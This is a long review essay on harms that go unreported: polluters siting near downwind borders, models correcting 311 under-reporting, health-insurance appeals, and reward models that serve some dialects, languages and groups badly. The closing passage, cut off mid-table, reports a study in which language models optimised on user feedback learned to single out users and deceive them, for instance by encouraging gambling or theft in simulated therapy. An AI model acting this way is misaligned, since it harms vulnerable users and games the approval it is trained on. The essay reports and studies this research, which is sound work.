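A company building a new plant has more choice about where its smoke goes than one running an existing plant. If it builds near a state's downwind border, much of the smoke will reach people outside the state, who can't vote for or against the officials who approved the plant.

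Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *Gone with the Wind*, tested whether air polluters in the continental United States favor sites near downwind state borders. They compared major air polluters with facilities that produce large amounts of hazardous waste, which doesn't blow away. Just counting polluters near borders would have been misleading, because state lines often follow rivers, which attract industry of every kind. They used records from 299 weather stations to estimate the prevailing wind at each site, then measured the distance to the downwind border. Air polluters were significantly more likely than the waste producers to be near that border, and the difference was larger for plants with highly toxic emissions.

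Monogan and colleagues also report that the pattern was weaker in states with stronger environmental programs and stronger in states that relied more on financial incentives to attract factories.

*Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), a summary from Indiana University, adds that the pattern was stronger where environmental organizations were more common, which suggests that companies were avoiding local opposition. If so, this is a positive cross-effect, because stronger opposition in one state leads to more pollution in the next. But this is a correlation, and states with many environmental groups differ from other states in many other ways. Monogan also told Vice, in *Why Some of the Worst Polluters in America Sit on State Borders*, that the team had never found a "smoking gun" in which someone recommended a site because the pollution would blow into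 the next state.

*Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) later found a similar pattern in power plants. It used the locations of past plants, administrative borders and prevailing winds to show that decision-makers disproportionately put coal plants where less of the pollution would reach their own county or state. They did not do this with natural-gas plants, which pollute less. Gas plants also need land, fuel and power lines, so if those needs explained why coal plants were near downwind borders, one might expect gas plants to be there too. More likely, neighbors have less to object to in a cleaner plant, and its owner has less reason to look for a site at the border.

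### When cleaning up costs less than moving

The results differ partly because the people responsible had different cheap ways to avoid trouble.

| Case | Cheapest response | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese plants that drew public complaints | Switch on equipment they already owned | It fell, with no clear sign of a rise elsewhere |
| Chinese factories near river monitors | Clean up only above the monitor | It fell upstream and mostly stayed downstream |
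| American counties with part-time air monitors | Cut pollution on monitoring days | It fell one day in six and otherwise stayed |
| New air polluters in the United States | Choose a site near the downwind border | It moved to the next state |

An existing factory can't easily move, so when complaints cause its owner enough trouble, the owner will usually clean up if the equipment is affordable. A company that hasn't built yet can choose another site for little more than the difference in land and transport costs, while better pollution controls may cost it money every year. This helps explain why the siting record looks so much worse than the results of the Chinese experiment. The same company might respond to complaints by cleaning up its old plant and building the next one where fewer people will object.

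Cheap abatement doesn't protect people whose harm isn't counted. Factories downstream of the river monitors could have installed the same treatment systems as their upstream neighbors, but officials had no reason to make them. In the American counties, cutting pollution on the one monitored day in six was enough to improve the record, so nobody had to pay for cleaner air on the other five.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly by varying the cost of abatement. The cases also differ in country, period and method, and the border studies compare plants' locations without tracking whether any plant moved. A better test would repeat the Chinese experiment with plants that lack the equipment and subsidize the equipment for half of them. If the explanation is right, complaints should reduce pollution at the subsidized plants, while the unsubsidized plants should more often shift production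 elsewhere. Researchers would have to follow the companies for several years and record where they built next.

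## Who complains, and how to estimate harm nobody reports

Every plant in the Chinese experiment had an emissions monitor, so the researchers could compare complaints with measured pollution. Most harms have no monitor. A city learns about rats, fallen branches and cold apartments mainly from people who call, so it has to use the same calls to estimate both how much harm there is and who reports it.

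The calls alone can't show both how many households have rats and what share of them call. Suppose two districts each send the city 60 rat complaints in a month. In one, 120 households have rats and half of them call. In the other, 600 households have rats and a tenth of them call. Another year of calls would only make the estimate of 60 a month more precise. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different situations produce the same data, so nobody can tell them apart without some further fact or assumption.

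Real rat complaints have been misleading in this way. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Washington, D.C., in which residents' reports of rodents did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

Occasionally a researcher can get a list of the victims. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) compared the customer databases of companies in nine fraud cases with the complaints about those companies. The cases had been pursued by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency where Raval was an economist. In the largest case, more than 12 million people lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and about one in 2,900 complained. In a business scheme that cost its victims about $2,800 each, one in seven complained.

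After accounting for income, education and other traits of each ZIP code, Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61 percent as the Black share of residents rises from zero to 100 percent, and by 43 percent for the same rise in the Hispanic share. The estimates differed clearly from zero in six of the nine cases for Black residents and five for Hispanic residents. The gap appeared for both small and large losses. Raval doubts that lack of information explains the gap, because someone who has lost thousands of dollars has good reason to find out where to complain, and suspects lower social trust instead.

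Raval then used these estimates to adjust a national count of complaints from 2015. Heavily Black areas filed only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few Black residents, but their estimated rate of fraud was more than three times as high. The adjustment assumes that nine frauds are typical of everything people complain about, and they may not be. However, surveys of victims also find that minorities are defrauded much more often.

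Researchers can rarely get a list like this. Three teams studying 311, New York City's non-emergency complaint line, instead relied on assumptions about how people report harm or where it occurs.

### Duplicate reports

When a branch falls on a busy street, several people may report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses the repeat reports to separate how readily people report fallen branches from how many branches fall. The first report establishes that the branch is there, and the speed at which others follow indicates how readily people in that area report.

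The simplest version of the calculation is:

reports per day = further reports on all incidents / total days of waiting after the first report

Suppose the reported branches in one district lie on the ground for a total of 1,000 days after their first reports, and draw 200 more reports in that time. That is 0.2 reports per branch per day, so a new branch lies there for an average of five days before its first report. If the branches in another district draw 50 more reports over the same total time, the average is 20 days. A branch that lies there for ten days has an 86 percent chance of being reported in the first district and a 39 percent chance in the second.

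The researchers have to choose the end of the waiting period carefully, because if they always stopped just before the second report, they would count no further reports anywhere. Liu and colleagues stopped when the city inspected or worked on the problem, or after 100 days, whichever came first.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, controlling for the type of problem, the tree's size and condition, and an inspector's assessment of the risk. Reports came about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, and about twice as fast in Manhattan as a whole. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens.

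Areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents reported faster, but the individual associations were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of residents went with a 5.8 percent higher reporting rate. Reporting speed also differed substantially between neighborhoods in Chicago, in data on 949,352 requests. Areas with more Black residents reported more slowly in both cities, but some other demographic patterns differed between the two.

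Researchers could check the estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays correlated strongly (0.88), but the correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore much better for comparing types of incidents and places than for working out how long a particular branch has been down.

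The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. This is plausible for a branch on a public street, but not for bed bugs in an apartment, where the only witnesses may live together. Even for trees, about two-thirds of incidents in the fitted model could not produce a second report. Liu and colleagues suggest that some were personal requests, or that officials had marked the site as already reported.

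The method learns only from incidents somebody reported, which is a bigger limitation for studying silent groups. If nobody on a street ever calls, the researchers have to estimate its reporting rate from other places. The estimates also describe places better than they describe residents. For example, a commuter who reports a branch in Manhattan raises the borough's rate, and may help a resident who would never have called.

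### Apartments without heat

Duplicate complaints are less useful when a boiler fails, because tenants in the same building can talk to each other before anyone calls. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses city data on each building. It covers 1.6 million heat and hot-water complaints over eight winters, from buildings with at least two apartments.

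One part of their model uses a building's age, depth, basement and boiler to predict whether its heat or hot water will fail during the winter. The other uses neighborhood characteristics, such as rent, age and language, to predict whether a household will call if there is a failure. If each household has a chance p of calling, the chance of at least one call from a building with u apartments is:

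1 − (1 − p)^u

In the fitted model, p is about 8 percent for a neighborhood with average characteristics. Someone would then report a failure about 21 percent of the time in a building with three apartments, and about 98 percent of the time in one with 50. Suppose that, based on its construction, each building has an estimated 40 percent chance of failure. If nobody calls all winter, the estimate falls to 34 percent for the small building and about 1 percent for the large one.

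To fit the model, a computer starts with guesses for both parts and estimates the chance of a hidden failure in each building with no complaints. It uses those estimates to improve the guesses, then repeats the process until the results barely change.

Households were less likely to report heating failures in neighborhoods with more people over 70, more families with children, or more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. One area of Staten Island had 265 apartments in three buildings reserved for elderly people. The buildings' construction suggested a high risk of heating failure, but residents made only 12 calls in eight winters. Boxer and colleagues had no independent record of the heating, so it may have worked better than the model predicted.

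The method assumes that a building's construction affects how often failures occur but not how readily tenants report them, and that the reverse is true of its neighborhood. The assumption about neighborhood is doubtful, because landlords in poor neighborhoods may neglect boilers that look sound in city records. Their tenants would then call more often, and the model would wrongly attribute the extra calls to a greater readiness to complain. The model also treats every call as evidence of a real failure.

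A second analysis compared buildings that had called at least once, matching them by size and length of outage. Areas with more elderly people, children or people with limited English again made fewer calls than expected, and this time the pattern included Spanish speakers. But the researchers used the first call to estimate when each outage began. If tenants waited a week before phoning, the outage would look a week shorter than it was.

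### Flooded neighbors

Floods often cover several adjacent neighborhoods, so if residents report flooding in every neighborhood around one with no reports, that one probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses this idea to estimate unreported street flooding in each New York City census tract.

They used the Ising model, a formula from physics in which each place tends to match its neighbors. Give every flooded tract a value of 1 and every dry tract a value of −1, and let S be the sum of a tract's neighbors' values. The chance that the tract flooded is then:

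P(flooded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

Here θ₀ reflects how common flooding is overall, and θ₁ reflects how strongly neighboring tracts resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15. If θ₀ were zero, a tract with six flooded neighbors would have an 86 percent chance of having flooded, compared with 14 percent for one with six dry neighbors.

The model then lowers its estimate because nobody in the tract has reported a flood. The estimate falls from 86 percent to 84 percent if residents report only one flood in ten, and to 38 percent if they report nine in ten.

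Agostini and colleagues combined data from three storms and estimated reporting rates of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 across the city's tracts. The average rate for white residents was 24 percent higher than for Black residents, 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 percent higher than for Asian residents.

The researchers had no record of which tracts had really flooded, so they tested whether the first few hours of reports after Ida could predict later ones. Their model did better than two methods that ignored under-reporting. But a version that gave every tract the same reporting rate did about as well, so the test provides little support for the estimated differences between groups.

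The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen, and that neighboring tracts tend to flood together. If a dozen adjacent tracts flood and nobody in them reports it, the model may estimate that the whole area stayed dry. Adjusting for demographics can help, but only if the model has learned the right adjustment from places where people did report.

Inspections provide a better check when they don't depend on complaints. Balachandar and colleagues combined 9.6 million 311 reports with about a million inspection ratings on subjects such as streets, parks and rats. They tried to exclude inspections that reports had triggered. When conditions were similar, neighborhoods with higher incomes, more white residents and more college graduates reported more. Predictions of inspection ratings were also much more accurate when they used both sources than when they used reports alone.

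A mismatch between reports and an independent measure doesn't always mean people are staying silent. Data-Smart City Solutions describes a comparison of residents' reports with street defects detected by a computer-vision system. Only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports had a detected defect within 50 meters, and 99 percent of the detected defects had no matching report. Residents tend to report urgent problems that disrupt their day, and may not care about every crack the system detects.

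### Appeals against health insurers

Appealing an insurance decision usually takes more effort than phoning about a branch. American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment a patient has already had, or deny prior authorization, which is approval given before treatment. The patient or doctor can then appeal to the insurer.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3 percent. Roughly a third of the appeals succeeded. Patients who lose may be able to take certain cases to an independent reviewer, but only 40 percent of consumers in a 2023 survey thought they had a right to an outside appeal.

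Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of the federal insurance program that mainly serves older people. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or providers appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals at least partly succeeded.

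More recent figures cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67 percent of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people with low incomes, and 43 percent in HealthCare.gov plans. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

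In the 2024 Medicare Advantage data, insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials on appeal and upheld about 2 percent. Nobody appealed the rest. If everybody had, insurers could have reversed anywhere from about 9 to 98 percent of denials. People may appeal only their strongest cases, so the high success rate of appeals doesn't show that most denials are wrong. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document.

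Poorer patients seem less likely to appeal insurance denials. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) found this in a survey of 1,340 American adults, and a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network reports a gap of 9 percentage points between people earning $25,000 and $100,000. Poorer patients may also have more denials to appeal. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11 percent of preventive-care claims from households earning under $30,000, compared with 1.02 percent for those earning at least $100,000.

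UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study of 51,299 denied claims. Low-income patients and their providers contested denials less often than patients with household incomes above $50,000, and won less often when they did. Patients from historically marginalized racial and ethnic groups also contested less often, but won more often than white patients. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only the clearest mistakes.

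The data didn't show who had contested a claim, the patient or the provider. A doctor's office can be an effective advocate because it wants the insurer to pay, but it has to cover the cost of appealing. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which that cost equaled roughly half the denied revenue.

### What software would learn from overturned denials

Suppose an insurer trains software to flag the denials most likely to be wrong, so that staff can recheck them. The insurer labels a denial 1 if an appeal overturned it and 0 otherwise. Most of the zeros are denials that nobody appealed, so the software's predictions reflect both which denials are wrong and which patients appeal.

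Suppose two groups receive the same number of denials, and 1,000 in each group are wrong. People in the first group appeal 10 percent of their wrongful denials, and people in the second appeal 1 percent. If all of those appeals succeed and every other denial stands, the software's data will include 100 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. The software will then estimate that a denial in the second group is a tenth as likely to be wrong as one in the first.

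Staff would then spend most of their time correcting the first group's denials and neglect the mistakes made on the second group's claims. If the insurer also had to keep total spending constant, it could shift harm onto the second group by denying more of their claims to pay for the first group's corrections.

Training only on appealed denials would avoid treating a denial as correct just because nobody appealed it. But if one group appeals only its clearest cases, the software will overestimate how often that group's other denials are wrong. The insurer could instead have independent reviewers examine a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

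Overturned denials are also very rare, making up about one in a thousand denials in the HealthCare.gov plans. Software that predicted no denial would be overturned would be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

Several class-action lawsuits accuse national insurers of using algorithms to wrongly deny claims. The lawsuits don't show that any insurer trained its software on appeals, so this example remains hypothetical.

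### Where poorer areas complain more

People in disadvantaged areas don't always complain less. In a separate study of millions of consumer complaints, Raval found more complaints per person in heavily Black communities, though fewer in heavily Hispanic ones. *What Determines Consumer Complaints?* (Raval 2016) also found higher rates in areas with more unemployment and only small differences by income. The victim lists suggest that people in heavily Black communities may complain less often per fraud but experience much more fraud, which could explain the higher complaint rates there.

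That explanation works less well for the heating complaints, because Boxer and colleagues tried to account for how often the heat failed. Households were less likely to report a failure in neighborhoods with higher rents, and more likely to in neighborhoods with more Black or unemployed residents. The researchers suspect that managers of expensive buildings often fix the problem before anyone calls the city. They also note that Black residents tend to live in areas with larger buildings and more frequent heating problems, and that their model may not fully separate the effects of these conditions from a greater tendency to call.

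These are good reasons for caution, but the second analysis found the same pattern among buildings of similar size with outages of similar estimated length. Tenants whose landlord ignores them may call the city because they have no better option, while wealthier tenants can more easily pay for a hotel or move.

The evidence from tree reports was also mixed. Liu and colleagues found no clear link between poverty and reporting speed, and people reported slightly faster in areas with more renters or Hispanic residents. They also cite research from India in which marginalized communities tended to use formal channels to reach the government, while dominant groups used informal ones.

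Even voter turnout, which Hamilton used to measure a community's ability to resist waste facilities, doesn't predict every kind of complaint. In New York, residents of areas with higher turnout tended to report tree problems faster but were less likely to report heating failures. A city that relies on complaints might therefore overlook different people when it repairs boilers than when it clears branches. Anyone using reporting rates to reweight complaints, or to judge whose harms AI raters miss, would need to estimate those rates separately for each type of harm and reporting channel.

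## Who rates AI systems, and whom reward models serve badly

Anyone with a phone can call a city's complaint line, even if many people never do. AI companies usually choose their raters, so a person whom no company hires can't send a rating, however willing they are to complain. A coverage gap is a difference between the people a system affects and the people whose feedback trains it. Ratings can fail people in four ways:

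- Some people are absent from the rater pool. If no rater reads Kazakh, no rating records whether an answer in Kazakh is any good.
- Some are in the pool, but the majority outvotes them. If 90 raters like a blunt answer and 10 find it insulting, the reward model mostly learns that blunt answers score well.
- Some suffer harm that raters can't see. A rater without medical training may prefer a confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose.
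- Some never use the system. When someone asks a chatbot for a partner's phone PIN, the partner has no button to press.

Hiring more varied raters helps include groups missing from the rater pool, but the majority may still outvote the new raters, who may be no better than the others at noticing a dangerous dose in an AI system's answer.

### What developers disclose about raters

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents on six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic published demographic figures for their raters in 2022. The 40 contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 project spoke English, three-quarters were under 35, and 90 percent had an undergraduate or master's education. Chalkidis reports that 53 percent were based in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, although the 53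 percent figure may describe ethnicity rather than location. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States. About 68 percent were White, and roughly 80 percent were 45 or younger.

OpenAI also screened applicants partly on how well their judgments matched those of its researchers. This makes ratings more consistent but excludes people who disagree with the researchers about what is offensive.

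Companies have disclosed much less since then. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, found no further information about raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic wrote that it works with outside data-work platforms and that Claude 2 used some non-English feedback, but didn't say how much. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain projects, which may not include preference ratings.

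Openness in general seems to have declined too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index added new questions and new companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

Researchers have built broader public datasets. PRISM contains conversations with language models and survey answers from more than 1,500 people around the world. Community Alignment, described by Wojtowicz and colleagues, has over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. Both are a big improvement on 40 contractors, but a dataset from five countries still leaves out most of the world. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that PRISM may have too many English speakers and people with internet access.

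### Languages with few resources

Language models work less well in languages with little text to learn from. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) kept the content and questions the same and changed only the language. For 16 languages outside the best-resourced class, the average gap was 0.077 on the paper's scale when measured against English, and 0.016 when measured against Portuguese, a well-resourced language. Human annotators who compared answers in pairs also noticed the difference. Tests in English may therefore overstate the quality that speakers of these languages receive.

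This doesn't show that missing raters are the cause, since the models also had less training text in those languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) comes closer by comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Post-training reduced accuracy on a test of linguistic ability at every resource level, and more so in languages with fewer resources.

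But most of the gap seems to exist before post-training. At that point, Google's Gemma 4 model scored 98.9 percent in the best-resourced languages, while every model scored 60 to 69 percent in the least-resourced ones, where guessing would give 50. Post-training also involves much more than ratings, so the loss it adds may come from other, mostly English training material.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that reward models and other AI evaluators gave higher scores to answers in languages with fewer resources, although one might expect lower scores in languages the models have rarely processed. The paper compared scores for the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations.

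A reward model can give answers in a language higher scores and still serve its speakers badly. Suppose a developer blocks every answer that scores below 5. If the reward model adds two points to everything in Kazakh, bad answers that the developer would have blocked in English will reach Kazakh speakers. AI evaluators may also be worse at telling good answers from bad in languages like Kazakh. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested AI judges that handle both images and text, and most of them did worst in Kazakh.

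### African American Language

Dialects allow a closer test, because researchers can change the wording of an answer while keeping its meaning nearly the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated everything into the dialect, using grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked.

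All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was modest, at about 4 percentage points, but some individual mistakes were serious. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model correctly favored a refusal. When the same question left out the verb "is", as speakers of the dialect often do, the model favored an answer that gave the PIN, which would harm the partner whatever dialect the partner spoke.

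Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in standard English and African American Language. All 17 models scored the texts machine-translated into the dialect lower, by between 0.4 and 1 standard deviation. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, the models gave higher scores to replies in standard English, so training on those scores would discourage a chatbot from replying in the user's dialect.

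The results were quite different for pairs of texts that people had written. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. Awkward translation may therefore explain part of the low score for the machine-translated texts. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which isn't what reward models normally score. A collection of human-written prompts and answers in both varieties would be a better test.

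Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data that trains reward models, and suggest this partly explains the loss of accuracy. That is plausible, but adding more of the dialect to the data wouldn't reveal what its speakers want from a chatbot. They cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

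### Gaps between groups of users

Li and colleagues used PRISM to compare nine reward models with the people who had rated the answers. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the reward model and the user preferred the same one. A group's agreement rate is the share of pairs on which they did. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, in percentage points.

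| How the researchers grouped people | Smallest gap in any model | Largest gap in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant in all nine models, and those by religion and location in eight. But the measure uses only the two most extreme groups, so chance alone tends to make it larger when there are many groups and some are small. That could be why the gap for religion, with about ten groups, is so much larger than the gap for gender.

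Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion arise because companies hire many raters in a few countries where people speak good English and wages are low. They had no records of who rated the training data, so this is a conjecture. The gaps may instead come from the existing language models that developers usually build reward models from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that biases carry over from that earlier stage.

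Two of the nine models started from the same base model but learned from different preference data, which helps to separate these explanations. The gap between religious groups was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other, and the gap between locations was 8.1 and 5.1. The preference data therefore seems to matter, though these gaps don't show which raters were missing from it.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, and then scored the answers. Answers in the voice of Americans scored higher than those in the voice of Latin Americans, and non-religious answers scored higher than Muslim or Buddhist ones. This is weaker evidence, because a reward model may have penalized GPT-4o's caricature of a group rather than views its members would express.

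The people reward models serve badly aren't always disadvantaged. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with the percentages of people who chose each answer. The models most closely matched people with incomes under $30,000, people with little formal education, and Southerners. They least closely matched Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across models.

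This ranking may be partly due to the method. A reward model that doesn't strongly favor any answer will spread its percentages fairly evenly, so it looks close to any group whose members disagree and far from any group that mostly agrees. That would help explain why both the very liberal and the very conservative ranked near the bottom. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer models may differ.

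Sharing a group's opinions is also different from treating its members well. When Elle tested the same models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes, they did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That alone might not affect training, because common methods compare answers to the same prompt, and a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which would train a chatbot to respond differently depending on the race or gender mentioned.

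### What happens when developers pool everyone's feedback

Standard RLHF combines all labelers' comparisons into one reward model without tracking who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained model benefits or harms each person as much, on average, as a procedure that picks one labeler at random for each question and answers as that labeler would.

Suppose question z has two possible answers, A and B. Let q(n | z) be the chance that labeler n is the one who rates question z, and let p(n, z) be the chance that this labeler picks A. The share of labels that favor A is the sum over all labelers:

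μ(z) = Σ q(n | z) × p(n, z)

This is also the chance of getting A from a randomly drawn labeler.

The proof describes the difference between A and B as a list of features, α(z), such as how much longer or more cautious A is. Each person's gain from A is a weighted sum of those features. RLHF looks for a single set of weights that best predicts everyone's choices. Let s(z) be the resulting chance that the model picks A. At the best fit, the errors must average out to zero for every feature:

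average over all questions of (μ(z) − s(z)) × α(z) = 0

If they didn't, the developers could improve the fit by changing the weight on one of the features. A person's benefit from the model, compared with a coin toss, is the average of their gain from A times (s(z) − ½). That gain is a weighted sum of the same features, so replacing s(z) with μ(z) doesn't change the average benefit. The model may still differ from the random labeler on any particular question.

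This can hurt people in the pool. Suppose 80 of 100 labelers would each gain 1 point from A, the other 20 would each lose 5, and everyone picks the answer that is better for them. The model picks A 80 percent of the time. Compared with a coin toss, each person in the majority gains 0.3 points and each person in the minority loses 1.5. The majority gains 24 points in total and the minority loses 30, so a coin toss would have been better overall.

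Someone who is never drawn is in a worse position. If q(n | z) is zero for every question, that person's preferences have no weight in μ(z) unless some labeler cares about them. Without such a labeler, training would produce the same model whatever the person wanted. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't state this consequence, but it follows from their formula.

Labelers' concern for outsiders also has to be strong enough to change their choices. Suppose every labeler gains 1 point from A and an outsider loses 5. If labelers give the outsider's loss a tenth of the weight of their own, it counts as half a point, and they still pick A. They switch to B only if they give it more than a fifth. When choices are less predictable, weaker concern would change some ratings, but only if labelers know about the outsider's loss.

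The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features. A harm that no feature captures can't affect the result.
- Training and real use involve the same mix of questions. This is false if raters work mostly in English and users write in many languages.
- Training reaches the best fit.
- The finished model picks answers with the probabilities it learned. A model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would pick A every time in the example, and each person in the minority would lose 2.5 points instead of 1.5.

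The conclusion about people who are never sampled as raters requires far fewer assumptions. Training on ratings can't respond to preferences that no rating reflects, whatever the features or the mix of questions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their framework to 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. Both pooling feedback and choosing the answers with the greatest total benefit left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. Some of the harm therefore comes from disagreement among annotators, which no way of combining ratings can remove. However, the paper also derives methods that limit how much any one person loses.

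### Raters who judge harm to other people

Developers could reply that raters can recognize harms that they don't suffer themselves. For example, a nurse in Ohio can spot a dangerous dose in advice meant for a patient in Kenya. Companies do ask raters about harm. Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and then choose the more harmful of two. OpenAI used a rating form to ask whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class.

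This is a good reply to part of the problem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about a question such as whether an answer is harmful, or have authority over how the system should behave. If raters provide evidence, it matters whether they can recognize the harm, and a well-trained outsider may do that better than the victim. If they have authority, the patient still has no say, even if the nurse judges well.

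But the instructions labelers receive can undo much of the benefit. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they rated the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Chalkidis also found no mention of OpenAI using the separate answers about harm to train the reward model. A labeler could therefore notice that a letter was cruel to its recipient and still rank it first because it gave the user what they asked for.

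Judgments of harm can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their analysis of existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major papers on RLHF don't report how often raters agreed, so readers can't tell how common this problem is.

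Laboratories also train models on written principles, which can protect people whom no rater represents. Anthropic has AI models judge answers against a document it calls a constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights. A rule against revealing other people's private information could protect the partner whose PIN someone wants, even if every user would rather have the PIN.

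So a person with no weight in the ratings can still have some influence on the finished system, depending on who writes the principles and how well the AI judge applies them. Chalkidis found that developers mostly choose the objectives themselves and rarely explain which takes priority when two conflict. An AI judge that does badly in Kazakh may also miss a violation written in Kazakh, so training on principles could leave out some of the same people as training on ratings does.

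### Unequal service is not harm shifting

The tests on dialects and groups show that one important part of training works less well for some people, and the language tests show that finished models perform unequally. These results are good evidence of unequal service, but they don't show that serving some people badly improved the service for others. For example, a reward model's mistakes in African American Language don't make it more accurate in standard English.

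Limited evidence suggests that reward models can improve for all groups at once. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups in all eight reward models it tested, but two of the best performers had much smaller differences than the rest. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, and a better model could still serve one group at another's expense on questions where their interests conflict.

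Most of this evidence also concerns people as users or raters. Elle's surveys included people whether or not they used chatbots, but measured opinions, not harm from a chatbot's answers. The theorem gives a reason to worry about people harmed by a system they never use, but it doesn't measure how often that harm occurs.

Measuring how one group's ratings affect the answers another group gets would show whether a coverage gap shifts harm. The gap would be shifting harm if adding ratings from speakers of standard English made a chatbot's answers worse for speakers of African American Language, and it would be neglect if those answers stayed as poor as before.

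## What systems trained on human feedback have learned to do

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on user feedback and compared their behavior before and after. The models learned to pick out particular users and harm them. The researchers presented this work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

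### Singling out users who approve of harmful answers

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, most played by another copy of the same model. The simulator rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

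They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble, and wrote about 130,000 different openings for them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a habit such as gambling, smoking or theft | To encourage the habit |
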